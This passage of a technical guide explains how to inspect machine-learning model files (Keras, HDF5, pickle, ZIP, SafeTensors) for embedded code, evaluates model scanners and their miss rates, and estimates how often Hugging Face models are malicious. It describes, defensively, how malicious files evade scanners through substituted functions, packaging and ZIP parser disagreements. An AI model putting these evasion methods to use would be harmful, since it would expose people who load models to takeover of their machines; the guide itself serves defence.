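For each table, the inspector checks `module` and `class_name`. It reports `Lambda`, `__lambda__` and the Keras 2 marker `"function_type": "lambda"`. It compares every other pair with an allowlist, which contains pairs such as `keras.layers` with `Dense`, and reports any that are missing. The allowlist must also include the initializers, optimizers and number types that ordinary layers refer to.

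Listing pairs is more work than allowing everything whose module starts with `keras`, but Keras 3.9 took that shortcut and let through its own download function. Listing pairs also makes it easy to leave out layers that deserve a person's attention, such as `TorchModuleWrapper` and `TFSMLayer`, which load models in other formats, and `StringLookup` when its vocabulary is a file location. Searching for long base64 strings is no substitute for reading the names, because a Lambda layer can also name a function from Python's standard library, as JFrog notes.

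The YAML settings in a `.nemo` file need the same treatment, since their `_target_` entries name the classes to create. The inspector should read the YAML in a parser's safe mode, because some YAML loaders can themselves create arbitrary objects.

### Reading .h5 files and pickles

A complete model in an `.h5` file has the same kind of description in an attribute called `model_config`, which the `h5py` library can read without involving Keras:

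```
with h5py.File("model.h5", "r") as f:
    text = f.attrs.get("model_config")
```

If the attribute is missing, the file probably contains only weights. If it is present, the inspector can walk through it in the same way, but Keras 2 often wrote a class name without a module, so the inspector has to compare class names alone. The training settings are in a separate attribute, `training_config`.

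`h5py` can also list an HDF5 file's links and the declared shape of every array without reading any weights. This would show the external links and enormous empty arrays that newer Keras versions guard against. The same check works on the `model.weights.h5` entry of a `.keras` file.

The command `python -m pickletools model.pkl` lists a pickle's opcodes without executing them. For a PyTorch archive, a program can read the bytes of the `data.pkl` entry and pass them to `pickletools.genops`, which returns each opcode with its argument and position.

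Zhao and colleagues went through all of pickle's opcodes and listed six that can take part in running code: REDUCE, GLOBAL, OBJ, INST, NEWOBJ and NEWOBJ_EX. ModelAudit's list includes STACK_GLOBAL too. Finding them settles little, since an ordinary PyTorch state dict uses GLOBAL to fetch names such as these:

```
collections     OrderedDict
torch._utils    _rebuild_tensor_v2
torch           FloatStorage
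```

The inspector lists the names the pickle imports and compares them with an allowlist. For GLOBAL, the name is the opcode's argument. For STACK_GLOBAL, the inspector has to work out which strings were on the stack, and should report the pickle if it can't.

Python executes a pickle's opcodes as it reads them, so it may call a function before it reaches damaged data and stops with an error. A pickle that makes `genops` fail halfway may therefore still be harmful to load. PyTorch files from before version 1.6 hold several pickles in a row. `genops` stops at the end of the first, so the inspector has to start again from the next byte.

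### A worked example

Suppose a recipient gets `model.keras`, an invented file of 7,000,080,490 bytes, or about 7 GB. It contains five entries, all uncompressed:

| Entry | Starts at byte | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| `metadata.json` | 0 | 64 |
| `config.json` | 107 | 48,210 |
| `model.weights.h5` | 48,358 | 7,000,000,000 |
| `assets/vocab.txt` | 7,000,048,424 | 31,508 |
| `../../other/notes.txt` | 7,000,079,978 | 12 |

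The index follows at byte 7,000,080,041. A short header precedes each entry's data. For `metadata.json`, the header is 43 bytes (30 fixed bytes plus 13 for the name), so the next entry starts at byte 43 + 64 = 107.

In outline, `config.json` looks like this, with most layers left out:

```
{"module": "keras", "class_name": "Sequential",
 "config": {"name": "classifier", "layers": [
   {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "InputLayer", ...},
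   {"module": "keras", "class_name": "Sequential",
    "config": {"name": "prepare", "layers": [
      {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "InputLayer", ...},
      {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Lambda",
       "config": {"name": "scale",
                  "function": {"class_name": "__lambda__", ...}}}]}},
   {"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", ...},
   ...]}}
```

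The top-level list contains an input layer, a small model called `prepare` and some ordinary layers. An inspector that read only this list would miss the Lambda layer inside `prepare`.

The inspector reads the following parts of the file:

| Part | Bytes read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 512 | Identify the format |
| End records | 98 | Find the index |
| Index | 351 | List names, sizes and positions |
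| Five entry headers | 247 | Compare with the index |
| `metadata.json` | 64 | Find the Keras version |
| `config.json` | 48,210 | Search for code and names |
| Total | 49,482 | |

It reads the first 512 bytes twice, since they overlap with the first two entries. Even so, the total is less than a hundred-thousandth of the file. The inspector reports:

```
FORMAT   ZIP at start and end of file, matches .keras
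ENTRIES  5 in the index, 5 headers, no gaps between them
REJECT   ../../other/notes.txt
         name leads outside the target directory
READ     top.config.layers[1].config.layers[1]
         Lambda layer "scale" with embedded bytecode
RESULT   REJECT (49,482 bytes read)
```

Positions count from zero, so the path leads to the second layer inside the second layer. Keras would extract the badly named entry harmlessly, but the inspector still rejects the file because whoever added the entry may have changed other parts too. There is then no point in examining the weights.

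The Lambda layer still belongs in the report. If the sender blames a faulty packing script and sends a clean archive, the recipient will already know that the model contains code. The code may be a harmless division by 255, but to find out, a person would have to decode and read it as described for Lambda layers.

### Checking a remote file before downloading it

Many ZIP readers work from back to front, according to heise online's *Archive abysses*. They first find the end record, which gives the position of the index, and the index gives the position of each entry. The format dates from the time of floppy disks. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains that programs can add or replace files by appending to the end, without rewriting an archive that might be on another disk.

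For a model on a web server, this means that the recipient can inspect the file before downloading it. HTTP, the protocol of the web, has range requests, which ask for part of a file. For the 7 GB example, two requests are enough:

1. The last 65,536 bytes contain the end records, the index, and the headers of the last two entries.
2. The first 65,536 bytes contain `metadata.json`, all of `config.json`, and the header of the weights.

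That is 131,072 bytes, or about 0.002% of the file. If `config.json` were somewhere else, the inspector would find its location in the index and need a third request to read it. Python's `zipfile` accepts any object that behaves like a file, so a programmer can write a small class that turns each read into a range request and leave the rest of the inspector unchanged. Some servers ignore range requests and send the whole file, so the client should check the reply and stop the transfer if that happens.

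Other formats are less convenient. The inspector needs roughly one request per entry for an uncompressed TAR archive, which is fine for a `.nemo` file with a dozen entries. It has to download a gzip-compressed archive from the beginning because it can't jump ahead in the compressed data. An HDF5 file can keep its attributes almost anywhere, so the number of requests varies.

A remote check is useful for deciding against a download, but the server might send a different file for the actual download, by accident or on purpose. The recipient should therefore repeat the inspection on the local copy before loading it.

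### Deciding what to do with each finding

The inspector sorts its findings into three groups. "Reject" means deleting the file or asking for another. "Read" means a person examines the part in question before anyone loads the model. "Pass" means the inspector found no reason to stop, and the model can be loaded with the usual precautions.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Format unknown, or different from what the extension stands for | Reject |
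| Name that leads outside the target, or any link or device file | Reject |
| Repeated name, encrypted entry or unusual compression method | Reject |
| Entry headers that disagree with the index, or data outside any entry | Reject |
| Expansion or total size above the limit | Reject |
| `config.json` missing, too large or not valid JSON | Reject |
| Extra file that the format doesn't normally contain | Read |
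| Lambda layer with embedded bytecode | Read |
| Module, class or function that is not on the allowlist | Read |
| Layer that opens a file or a model in another format | Read |
| External link or implausibly large array in an HDF5 file | Reject |
| Pickle whose names are all on the allowlist | Pass |
| Pickle with any other name | Read |
| Name of a function that starts programs or runs text as code | Reject |
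| Inspection crashed, ran out of time or didn't finish | Reject |
| Every check finished and none of them found anything | Pass |

A structural fault in the archive is enough to reject a file, because legitimate files almost never have one. PyPI tested this on Python packages, which are also ZIP archives, before it began refusing malformed uploads. Of the 15,000 most downloaded projects, 13,468 published packages in the ZIP-based wheel format, and 13,460 of those had no problem. Four of the other eight had only left a file out of a list, and the only ZIP format faults among the eight were duplicate or mismatched entries. There is no comparable survey of model files, but a few libraries write nearly all of them, so malformed ones are probably rare too.

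Code and unfamiliar names should be read before the file is accepted or rejected, because honest authors also use Lambda layers and custom classes. Rejecting all such files automatically is simpler, and someone who never needs these models can do so. A recipient who has no one able to read bytecode should also reject them and ask the author for a version with ordinary layers.

A script that checks only whether the scanner found anything bad can easily break the rule about unfinished inspections. Lan and colleagues put scanner results into six categories, with separate ones for a clean file, an unsupported file, an inconclusive scan and a scanner error, and such a script would treat all four as clean.

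### When the inspector and the loader disagree

The most serious objection to inspection is that the inspector and the loader are different programs and may not see the same contents. ZIP makes this possible by describing each entry twice, once in the header before its data and once in the index. An archive may also hold old versions of a file. Adding a new version doesn't remove the earlier one, and Larson notes that deleting a file can mean simply dropping it from the index, with the data left in place. A harmless example has two versions of the configuration:

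```
entries from front to back    config.json (divides by 255)
                              config.json (divides by 127.5)
entries in the index          config.json (divides by 127.5)
```

A program that reads from the front and stops at the first `config.json` finds a division by 255. Keras uses the index, so it would load the other `config.json`. An attacker could exploit this difference so that the inspector reads a clean configuration while Keras loads one that contains code.

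*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such disagreements are. The researchers built ZipDiff, a tool that generates odd ZIP files and compares how different programs read each one. They tested 50 ZIP readers in 19 programming languages and found that nearly every pair disagreed about some file. The disagreements fell into 14 types, ten of them new. The researchers used them to get past email security filters, fake the contents of office documents and alter signed Java archives without breaking the signature check.

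Similarly, the Python package installer uv extracted certain ZIP archives differently from pip, PyPI's own checks and Python's `zipfile`. A malware scanner using `zipfile` could have missed a file in a package it approved, and uv would have installed that file. Astral, which develops uv, fixed this in version 0.8.6 and reported that no malicious ZIPs of this kind had been found on PyPI.

An inspector has three defences against reading a model file differently from its loader. The simplest is to use the loader's own parser. Keras opens `.keras` files with Python's `zipfile` and parses the configuration with Python's `json`, so an inspector that uses both under the same version of Python will read the file as Keras does in nearly every case. The version matters because parsers change. In 2025, for example, Python's developers corrected how `zipfile` finds the index of very large archives (CVE-2025-8291).

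If a JSON object has the same key twice, Python keeps the last value, while a parser in another language may keep the first. An inspector can reject duplicates by passing `json.loads` an `object_pairs_hook` function, which receives the key-value pairs before Python merges them.

The second defence is to reject every ambiguous file, so that it doesn't matter which reading is right. PyPI now refuses ZIP archives with duplicate names, headers that don't match the index, data after the end, or more than one end record. The gap check in the worked example serves the same purpose. If each entry ends where the next one begins, and the last ends where the index begins, there is no room for a hidden entry. The check has to allow for the short record that some programs write after each entry's data. Larson reports that the reader with the fewest disagreements in the ZipDiff tests was one whose author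 had deliberately made it refuse doubtful archives, though it also rejects some that other programs accept.

The strictest option is for the inspector to copy the approved entries into a new archive, which Keras loads instead of the original. The inspector names the entries from its own allowlist and writes a new `config.json` from the parsed data. It copies the bytes directly between archives, so they never pass through a path that the sender chose. Rewriting the archive also removes any oddities in the original's structure. This takes 7 GB of disk space in the example, which is reasonable for an organisation that takes in models regularly but excessive for someone who wants to try one model. Rewriting the container doesn't clean up its contents, so a malicious Lambda layer or HDF5 link that the inspector missed would survive.

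### What a rule can tell about code

An inspection rule can show that code is present, but not what its author meant it to do. Digregorio and colleagues found that one of the rules run on models uploaded to Hugging Face flags any Keras Lambda layer as able to run code at load time, whatever the function inside does. Lan and colleagues distinguish a file built to do harm from one that merely contains something capable of running code.

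Rules about pickles have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues searched models on Hugging Face for risky functions and found 27 uses of `exec`, which runs text as code, and 3,775 of `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. They checked what the models passed to `getattr` and found no malicious uses. A rule that rejected every file with `getattr` would have produced thousands of false alarms, but a rule that ignored it could miss files that use it to fetch dangerous functions.

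Taint analysis, which follows data through a program, can narrow the question. MalHug uses it to look for suspicious combinations, such as code that reads the user's login name and then sends something over the network. Such a combination is better evidence than either action alone, but the analysis finds only combinations that somebody thought to look for.

The author's intention matters less than it might seem, because the recipient only has to decide whether to run the code. A recipient who reads a Lambda layer and can't explain it has a good enough reason to refuse the model, even if its author is innocent. An innocent author can usually replace the layer.

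The opposite problem is code that no rule recognises. Kellas and colleagues note that scanners such as picklescan work from denylists of unsafe functions. Python has a very large number of functions, and every installed package adds more, so such a list always has gaps. The procedure here therefore uses allowlists and has a person review anything unfamiliar. Fickling, a pickle analysis tool from the security company Trail of Bits, also uses allowlists. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that it compares a pickle's imports and operations with hand-made lists of trusted machine-learning libraries.

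The recipient has to maintain an allowlist, adding new layers as Keras releases them and checking each function before adding it. Some harmless models will also need manual review because they use names missing from the list. The extra work seems worthwhile, because a name missing from the allowlist wastes ten minutes of someone's time, whereas one missing from a denylist can let an attacker take over their machine. A short denylist is still useful for the few names, such as functions that start programs, that justify rejecting a file without further reading.

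### Protecting the inspector

The inspector also reads bytes that an attacker chose, and its parsers can have flaws. In CVE-2025-8194, a TAR entry with a negative position could send Python's `tarfile` back to a part it had already read, so it never finished. In CVE-2024-0450, `zipfile` didn't detect a kind of ZIP bomb with overlapping entries. `h5py` relies on a large library written in C, where a mistake in handling a malformed file could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code.

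Inspection is still less risky than loading. An attacker targeting the loader may need only a documented feature, such as a Lambda layer or a pickle's REDUCE opcode. Attacking the inspector requires an unfixed bug in a parser, and most such bugs only make the program crash or hang. Keeping Python and `h5py` up to date removes known bugs.

The inspector should still run as a separate process, in a container or virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials. It needs read access to one file and permission to write a short report. Time and memory limits stop a parser that never finishes. Lan and colleagues gave their three scanners 60, 10 and 5 seconds per file, but a time limit for general use has to allow for the largest files the recipient expects, or the inspector will reject harmless models because of their size.

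It helps to keep the inspector small, because each extra format it supports adds another parser. A team that accepts only `.keras` files can leave out support for TAR, HDF5 and pickle, and reject those files at the format check. The inspector also doesn't need to decode a Lambda layer's bytecode, since the person reading the layer does that on a different disposable machine.

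## Judging how far a model scanner's verdict can be trusted

Most people who receive a model file will run an existing scanner or check the label Hugging Face shows beside the file, rather than write their own inspector. Either way, they get a verdict of a word or two, such as "unsafe" or "no issue". How far they can trust it depends on whether the scanner could read the file's format, how its rules work, and how common malicious models are.

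### What the scanners read and how they decide

Anyone can run PickleScan, ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on their own computer. They examine a file without loading it, mostly by looking for the names of functions the file would import.

| Scanner | What it reads | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Pickles, including those in PyTorch archives | Denylist and allowlist of names |
| ModelScan | Pickles, Keras and TensorFlow models | Denylist of functions and operations |
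| Fickling | Pickles | Allowlist of names |
| ModelAudit | Pickles, PyTorch, NumPy and TensorFlow files, among others | Denylist, plus checks for known flaws and odd file structure |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling by the lists they use. When a pickle imports a function that is on no list, ModelScan passes it, Fickling flags it, and PickleScan marks it as suspicious, a milder warning than it gives for a function on its denylist.

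Such warnings often concern harmless models. Hugging Face warns about suspicious imports in one model that finds names in English text and has over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read its operations and then check them against the source code of the library that made it, which few users would do.

Hugging Face runs four scanners on uploaded models: PickleScan, the general antivirus program ClamAV, Protect AI's Guardian, and one from JFrog. Guardian compares each file with a published list of threat definitions. The final label is the most severe of their verdicts. In a survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of the 53 participants said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub that runs such scans.

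### Eleven test files on Hugging Face

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested whether that comfort was justified. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded eleven files several weeks after the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops became public. Six were undisguised files that exploited those flaws to open a command shell. The other five were Keras models for comparison: two with a Lambda layer that did nothing, two with no Lambda layer, and one with a malicious Lambda layer.

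| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.keras`, calls a function outside Keras (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, misuses Keras's own functions (CVE-2025-9906) | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| `.h5`, malicious Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras`, malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5`, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
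| `.keras`, harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.h5`, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| `.keras`, no Lambda layer | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| `.skops`, two malicious files | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle named `.skops` | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

PickleScan returned "not a pickle" for all eleven files and ClamAV returned "No issue". ClamAV's result is unsurprising, since it looks for ordinary malware.

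Protect AI's scanner marked the harmless Lambda layer as suspicious but passed the malicious one in the `.keras` file. JFrog's scanner marked both as unsafe, and its report on the harmless models mentioned malicious code that they didn't contain. In this test, an "unsafe" verdict from JFrog on a Keras model showed little more than the presence of a Lambda layer.

Protect AI's scanner caught the file that exploited CVE-2025-1550 because the company had written a rule for that kind of attack. Hugging Face had cited the CVE when it announced the new rules. JFrog's scanner missed the file. Scanners are much better at finding published attacks than new ones, but they may take time to detect even a published attack.

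PickleScan's verdict on the real pickle was wrong because of the file's name. When the researchers uploaded the same file under other extensions, PickleScan recognised it as a malicious pickle under only some of them. Lan and colleagues found that renaming files made no difference to three scanners, so the fault may lie in how Hugging Face chose which files to give to PickleScan. Hugging Face may have changed this since the test.

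### Skops files and the "Safe" label

Hugging Face introduced Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, in 2022. The two malicious Skops files received the same "Safe" label as the models that contained no code.

The JSON description inside a `.skops` archive is a tree of typed nodes. Before loading the file, the user calls `get_untrusted_types` to list the types that need approval, then passes the approved names to the loading function, which refuses the file if any of those types has not been approved. The protection therefore depends on the list being accurate and the user reviewing it carefully.

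Both malicious files made the list that the user reviews inaccurate. One used CVE-2025-54412, the flaw in which Skops checked one function name and ran another. The other used CVE-2025-54413, a flaw in how Skops checked nodes that fetch a method from an object. Skops checked the class and module that the node declared but not the method's name, so a node could start from a harmless object and reach Python's internals. Since version 0.12.0, the declared class must match the actual object, and the list includes the method's full name.

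The pickle named `.skops` exploited a third flaw, CVE-2025-54886. Skops loads a model to generate its model card, a page of documentation about the model. If the file wasn't a ZIP archive, Skops silently loaded it with joblib, a library that uses pickle. Since version 0.13.0, Skops has refused such a file unless the program sets `allow_pickle`.

None of Hugging Face's scanners supported Skops. Protect AI had no threat definitions for the format but still returned "No issue", the same verdict it gives a file it has checked and found clean. Because no scanner had reported a problem, the final label was "Safe". Hugging Face had itself promoted the format, and a user could reasonably have taken the label as confirmation that the format worked as intended.

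### Results on files with known answers

Ali and Case (2026) compared the four downloadable scanners in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, while evaluating their own tool, ModelShield. ModelShield runs a model and monitors its behaviour. The test set, assembled by Kellas and colleagues, contained 252 harmless pickle-based models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic.

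| Scanner and version | Malicious files flagged, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 82 | 91 |

PickleScan did best overall. ModelAudit found three more malicious files but flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Some of its false alarms came from a rule for a known CVE that also matched ordinary weights, and others from parameter names that resembled those of dangerous functions. ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms, all caused by `getattr`, which harmless models use routinely.

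Ali and Case reported that Fickling could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes. Its score depends partly on how the testers ran it, but Qin and colleagues also found that it flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could scan.

"Malicious" has a broad meaning in this set. When Ali and Case ran the 84 files, they found that one contained no attack and 16 only printed text. A scanner should still flag a pickle that calls `print`, because a model has no need to call it, but such a file is easier to catch than an attack by someone who wants to stay hidden.

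False-alarm rates also depend on the sample. Qin and colleagues tested 706 harmless pickle models from popular repositories, and PickleScan flagged 177 (25%), compared with 6% in the other test. Their sample was unusual because it consisted of 685 files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and 21 that it had labelled unsafe. ModelScan flagged about 4% of the files it could scan, but it couldn't scan about 30% of the whole collection.

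### The 41 malicious models found in 2026

Scanner developers may be familiar with known test files, so Ali and Case also ran the scanners on malicious models they had found themselves. They used ModelShield to check 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face.

| Scanner | Flagged, of 41 | Share |
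|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

These shares don't measure how well the scanners detect ordinary malware, because most of the 41 models seem to be demonstrations. In Ali and Case's published list, 31 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 11 mention ModelScan. Their creators probably made many of them to show that a particular scanner could be fooled, so that scanner did badly on them. When ModelShield found the 41 models, Hugging Face had flagged only six of them and some of the files in a seventh.

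The results show how a scanner performs when a file's author has tested the file against it first. Any serious attacker can do this, since these scanners are free to download.

Ali and Case classed two of the 41 as real malware. One gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it in that time. The repository presented it as a language model that should have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kB, which would have given a user who checked good reason not to load it.

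ModelAudit's three misses all happened because the scanner hung and never returned a verdict. Anyone who rejects files whose scans don't finish would have stopped all 41 models with ModelAudit alone. They would also have rejected some harmless models, given its 91 false alarms in the other test.

Fickling flagged 2 of 84 models in the first test and 33 of 41 in this one, mainly because the file formats differed. Nineteen of the 41 models were plain pickles, and it flagged every one. A scanner's overall score is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a particular file, and its score for that file's format is more useful.

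### Why scanners miss malicious files

Most malicious files that scanners miss get through for one of three reasons. Most commonly, the file calls a function that is missing from the scanner's denylist but does the same job as a forbidden one. The dangerous part may also be inside a container or compressed stream that the model-loading library can open but the scanner can't. Finally, the file may contain something that the library can handle but the scanner's parser can't, such as damaged data or an indirect reference to a function.

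Ali and Case measured the first two causes with test files based on published research. Each file contained code that read a private login key.

| Cause | Files | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different function with the same effect | 15 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| Packaging or encoding | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Fickling's allowlist caught every substituted function. All four scanners did worse on packaging, and a longer list of functions wouldn't help, because a scanner must first open the file the way the loading library does.

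Four more tests used harmful models in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, built from ordinary TensorFlow operations. ModelScan flagged two and ModelAudit flagged all four, but Ali and Case gave neither scanner credit because each returned the same findings for harmless models with the same operations.

### How often models are malicious

Published figures on malicious models mix two very different counts. A flagged model matched a scanner's rule, whereas someone has examined a confirmed one and found that it contains an attack. These are the main figures for Hugging Face:

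| Models examined | Number examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models up to July 2024 | 705,991 | Thousands of risky function names | 91 |
| Protect AI's scans up to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models | Not stated |
| Pickle files in popular repositories created from July 2025 to June 2026 | 8,859 | 21 "unsafe", 2,998 "caution" | None of the 21 |
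| Uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | Not stated | 41 |
| Further scans up to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | Not stated | 105 |

In the 2024 figures from Zhao and colleagues, about one model in 7,800 was malicious. Ali and Case found about one in 2,600 and then one in 2,100 in their two 2026 scans. The increase may be real, but the studies used different methods, and the 2024 total included 133,058 empty repositories. More researchers may also be uploading demonstrations, although some of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found were proofs of concept too. Ali and Case counted only four cases of real malware across both scans, or about one in 82,000 models.

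Flagged models are far more common. Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models would be nearly 4% of the repositories it had scanned. Qin and colleagues found that Hugging Face had labelled a third of the popular pickle files "caution". All 21 files with the stronger "unsafe" label were harmless, including one from a repository with 600,000 downloads a month. Popular files are less likely to be malicious than obscure ones, so this doesn't mean the "unsafe" label is always wrong.

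### What a flag means when malicious models are rare

Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious:

```
8 / 565 = 1.4%
```

The other 557 were false alarms, about 70 for every malicious model. The sample may contain more than 8 malicious models, because nobody inspected the models that no scanner flagged.

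Yet the same scanners looked accurate on the set of 336 known files. PickleScan flagged 95 of those, and 79 were malicious, or 83%. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of malicious files before any scan. A quarter of the test set was malicious, but only 8 in 10,000 of the hub sample were known to be. Applying PickleScan's test results to 10,000 models with that lower base rate gives:

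| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 7.5 (79 in 84) |
| Harmless | 9,992 | 634 (16 in 252) |
| Total | 10,000 | 642 |

Only 7.5 of the 642 flagged models, or 1.2%, would be malicious, because the 6% false-alarm rate applies to nearly ten thousand harmless models. The actual number of false alarms was lower, even with several scanners combined, presumably because the sample included models in SafeTensors and other formats that scanners would not be expected to flag.

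A flag still raised the chance that a model was malicious from 0.08% to 1.4%, nearly eighteenfold. A flag justifies reading the flagged part, but it is poor evidence for accusing the author.

The starting estimate is different for an unexpected file from a stranger. Suppose the recipient thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is malicious, which is an assumed figure. Based on PickleScan's results on the test set, a flag would raise that chance to 62%, and a clean result would lower it to 0.7%. If the sender had tested the file against scanners first, the 56% detection rate on the 41 models is a better guide. A clean result would then leave a 5% chance, which is too high for a program that can take over the recipient's computer.

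### Why the lack of malicious Keras files proves little

None of the 41 malicious models was a Keras file. One repository had "keras" in its name, but its malicious file was a pickle. This might suggest that attackers have lost interest in Keras, but TensorFlow and Keras models made up only about 0.8% of those scanned. If they were malicious as often as the average model, the expected number would be:

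```
41 × 0.008 = 0.33
```

With an expected number that low, there is a 72% chance of finding none. Even if Keras and TensorFlow models were malicious five times as often as average, a scan of this size would still find none about one time in five.

Older data suggest the opposite. Zhao and colleagues found that Keras files made up 2.7% of the models on Hugging Face, but 15 of the 91 malicious models (16%) used a Keras Lambda layer. Those models appeared between 2022 and 2024, and safe mode may have made the attack less attractive since then.

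The 2026 scan could also have missed malicious Keras files. ModelShield counts a model as malicious only if it detects harmful behaviour, and Ali and Case ran every model under Python 3.9, where bytecode saved by another Python version might have crashed before doing any harm.

### How to read each verdict

Before reading the verdict, the recipient should check that the scanner supports the file's format and that the scan finished. For a file on Hugging Face, this means opening each scanner's result, because the final label doesn't show which scanners didn't apply. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files in popular repositories with no valid scan result, about 7% of the pickle files they identified.

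| Verdict | What it tells the recipient | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" or "dangerous" | A rule for a serious threat matched, possibly on harmless code | Don't load the file. Find the function or layer that matched and read it, or ask the author for a version without it |
| "Suspicious" or "caution" | The file contains something the scanner doesn't recognise or that can be misused | Read the listed names. One warning is common in harmless pickles |
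| "No issue" | No rule matched, or the scanner had no rules for the format | Check that the scanner supports the format, then inspect the file as usual |
| "Safe" on Hugging Face | None of the hub's scanners reported a problem | Treat it in the same way as "no issue" |
| "Not a pickle", "not a model" or "unsupported format" | The scanner didn't examine the contents | Treat the file as unscanned, and check its format from its first bytes |
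| "Queued" or no result | The hub hasn't finished the scan | Wait, or scan the file locally |
| Crash, error or timeout | Something in the file stopped the scanner | Reject the file unless someone can explain the failure |

A recipient who uses a second scanner should choose one that reads more formats or uses a different kind of list. Two denylists tend to share gaps, and in the set of 336 files, PickleScan and ModelScan each raised 16 false alarms for the same reason. Scanner rules also go out of date, so a file that passed last year is worth scanning again with the scanner's latest version before anyone loads it.

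## Loading a model file after it has been inspected

Inspection can miss an attack that no rule covers, so the recipient still has to choose how to load the file. The strongest choice is a file that contains only numbers, because loading it never runs the sender's code. If no such file exists, a restricted loader can limit which functions the file may call. Isolation lets the sender's code run but leaves little that it can access, and monitoring only reports what the code did. The stronger measures require more from the sender or rule out more models, so most recipients will end up combining several.

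### Weights in SafeTensors format

The Keras example layer that turns three numbers into five has fifteen multipliers and five offsets. Stored as 32-bit numbers in a SafeTensors file, they take up 208 bytes in total:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The length of the header, 120, as a 64-bit whole number |
| 8 to 127 | The header, in JSON |
| 128 to 187 | The fifteen multipliers |
| 188 to 207 | The five offsets |

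The header is a single line, broken in two here to fit:

```
{"kernel":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[3,5],"data_offsets":[0,60]},
"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[5],"data_offsets":[60,80]}}
```

`F32` means a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, so fifteen of them take 60. The offsets count from the end of the header.

To load the SafeTensors file, the library reads the length of the JSON header from the first eight bytes, then reads the header itself. For each array, it checks that the number type is on a fixed list and that the shape matches the space the array occupies, then copies the numbers into memory. It treats names such as `kernel` and `bias` only as labels and never looks them up in Python. A pickle's GLOBAL opcode and the `class_name` entry in a Keras configuration both make the loader fetch something by name. SafeTensors has no equivalent, so whoever writes the file can choose the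 numbers and labels but can't make the loader fetch a function.

The library also rejects headers larger than 100 million bytes. It rejects files whose arrays overlap or have gaps between them, so data can't be hidden between arrays. A header may include a `__metadata__` entry, which holds pairs of text strings. That text is harmless unless some other program acts on it.

The main drawback is that the author has to have published the weights this way. Even if they have, the loader might load a different file. Kellas and colleagues found that popular repositories offering both pickle and SafeTensors versions were downloaded 1.7 billion times a month. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, passing `use_safetensors=True` makes the loader stop with an error if it finds no SafeTensors file, instead of falling back on the pickle. Kellas and colleagues also saw adapted versions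 of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle containing the training settings. The model runs without that file, so users don't have to download it.

A chat template is another kind of text that software acts on. It arranges a conversation into the form a language model expects, and it is written in Jinja, a language whose templates can contain logic. The template may be in a separate settings file or, with GGUF, in the model file's own metadata. GGUF is a format designed for running language models efficiently, and Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in it. But llama-cpp-python, a library that runs GGUF models, used to process these templates outside Jinja's sandbox, so a template could run Python code (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 added the sandbox. Because the weakness was in the program that used the metadata, the recipient should read the template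 as well as check the format.

### Code that comes with the repository

Using a model's weights requires code that implements its architecture. If a library the recipient already uses includes that architecture, no extra code is needed. Newer architectures often aren't in any library, so their developers put Python files with that code next to the weights.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of those models generate text. Transformers refuses to load a model with custom code unless the user passes `trust_remote_code=True`. It then downloads the Python files and runs them with all the user's permissions.

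The scan results on a model's page give little information about this code. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none of them reported anything in the code that runs during loading, because these tools mostly scan model files. Semgrep, which analyses source code, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. The most common weakness was unsafe deserialisation, such as loading a pickle. Most of these cases are probably careless rather than malicious, but a repository with SafeTensors weights can still load a pickle through its own code.

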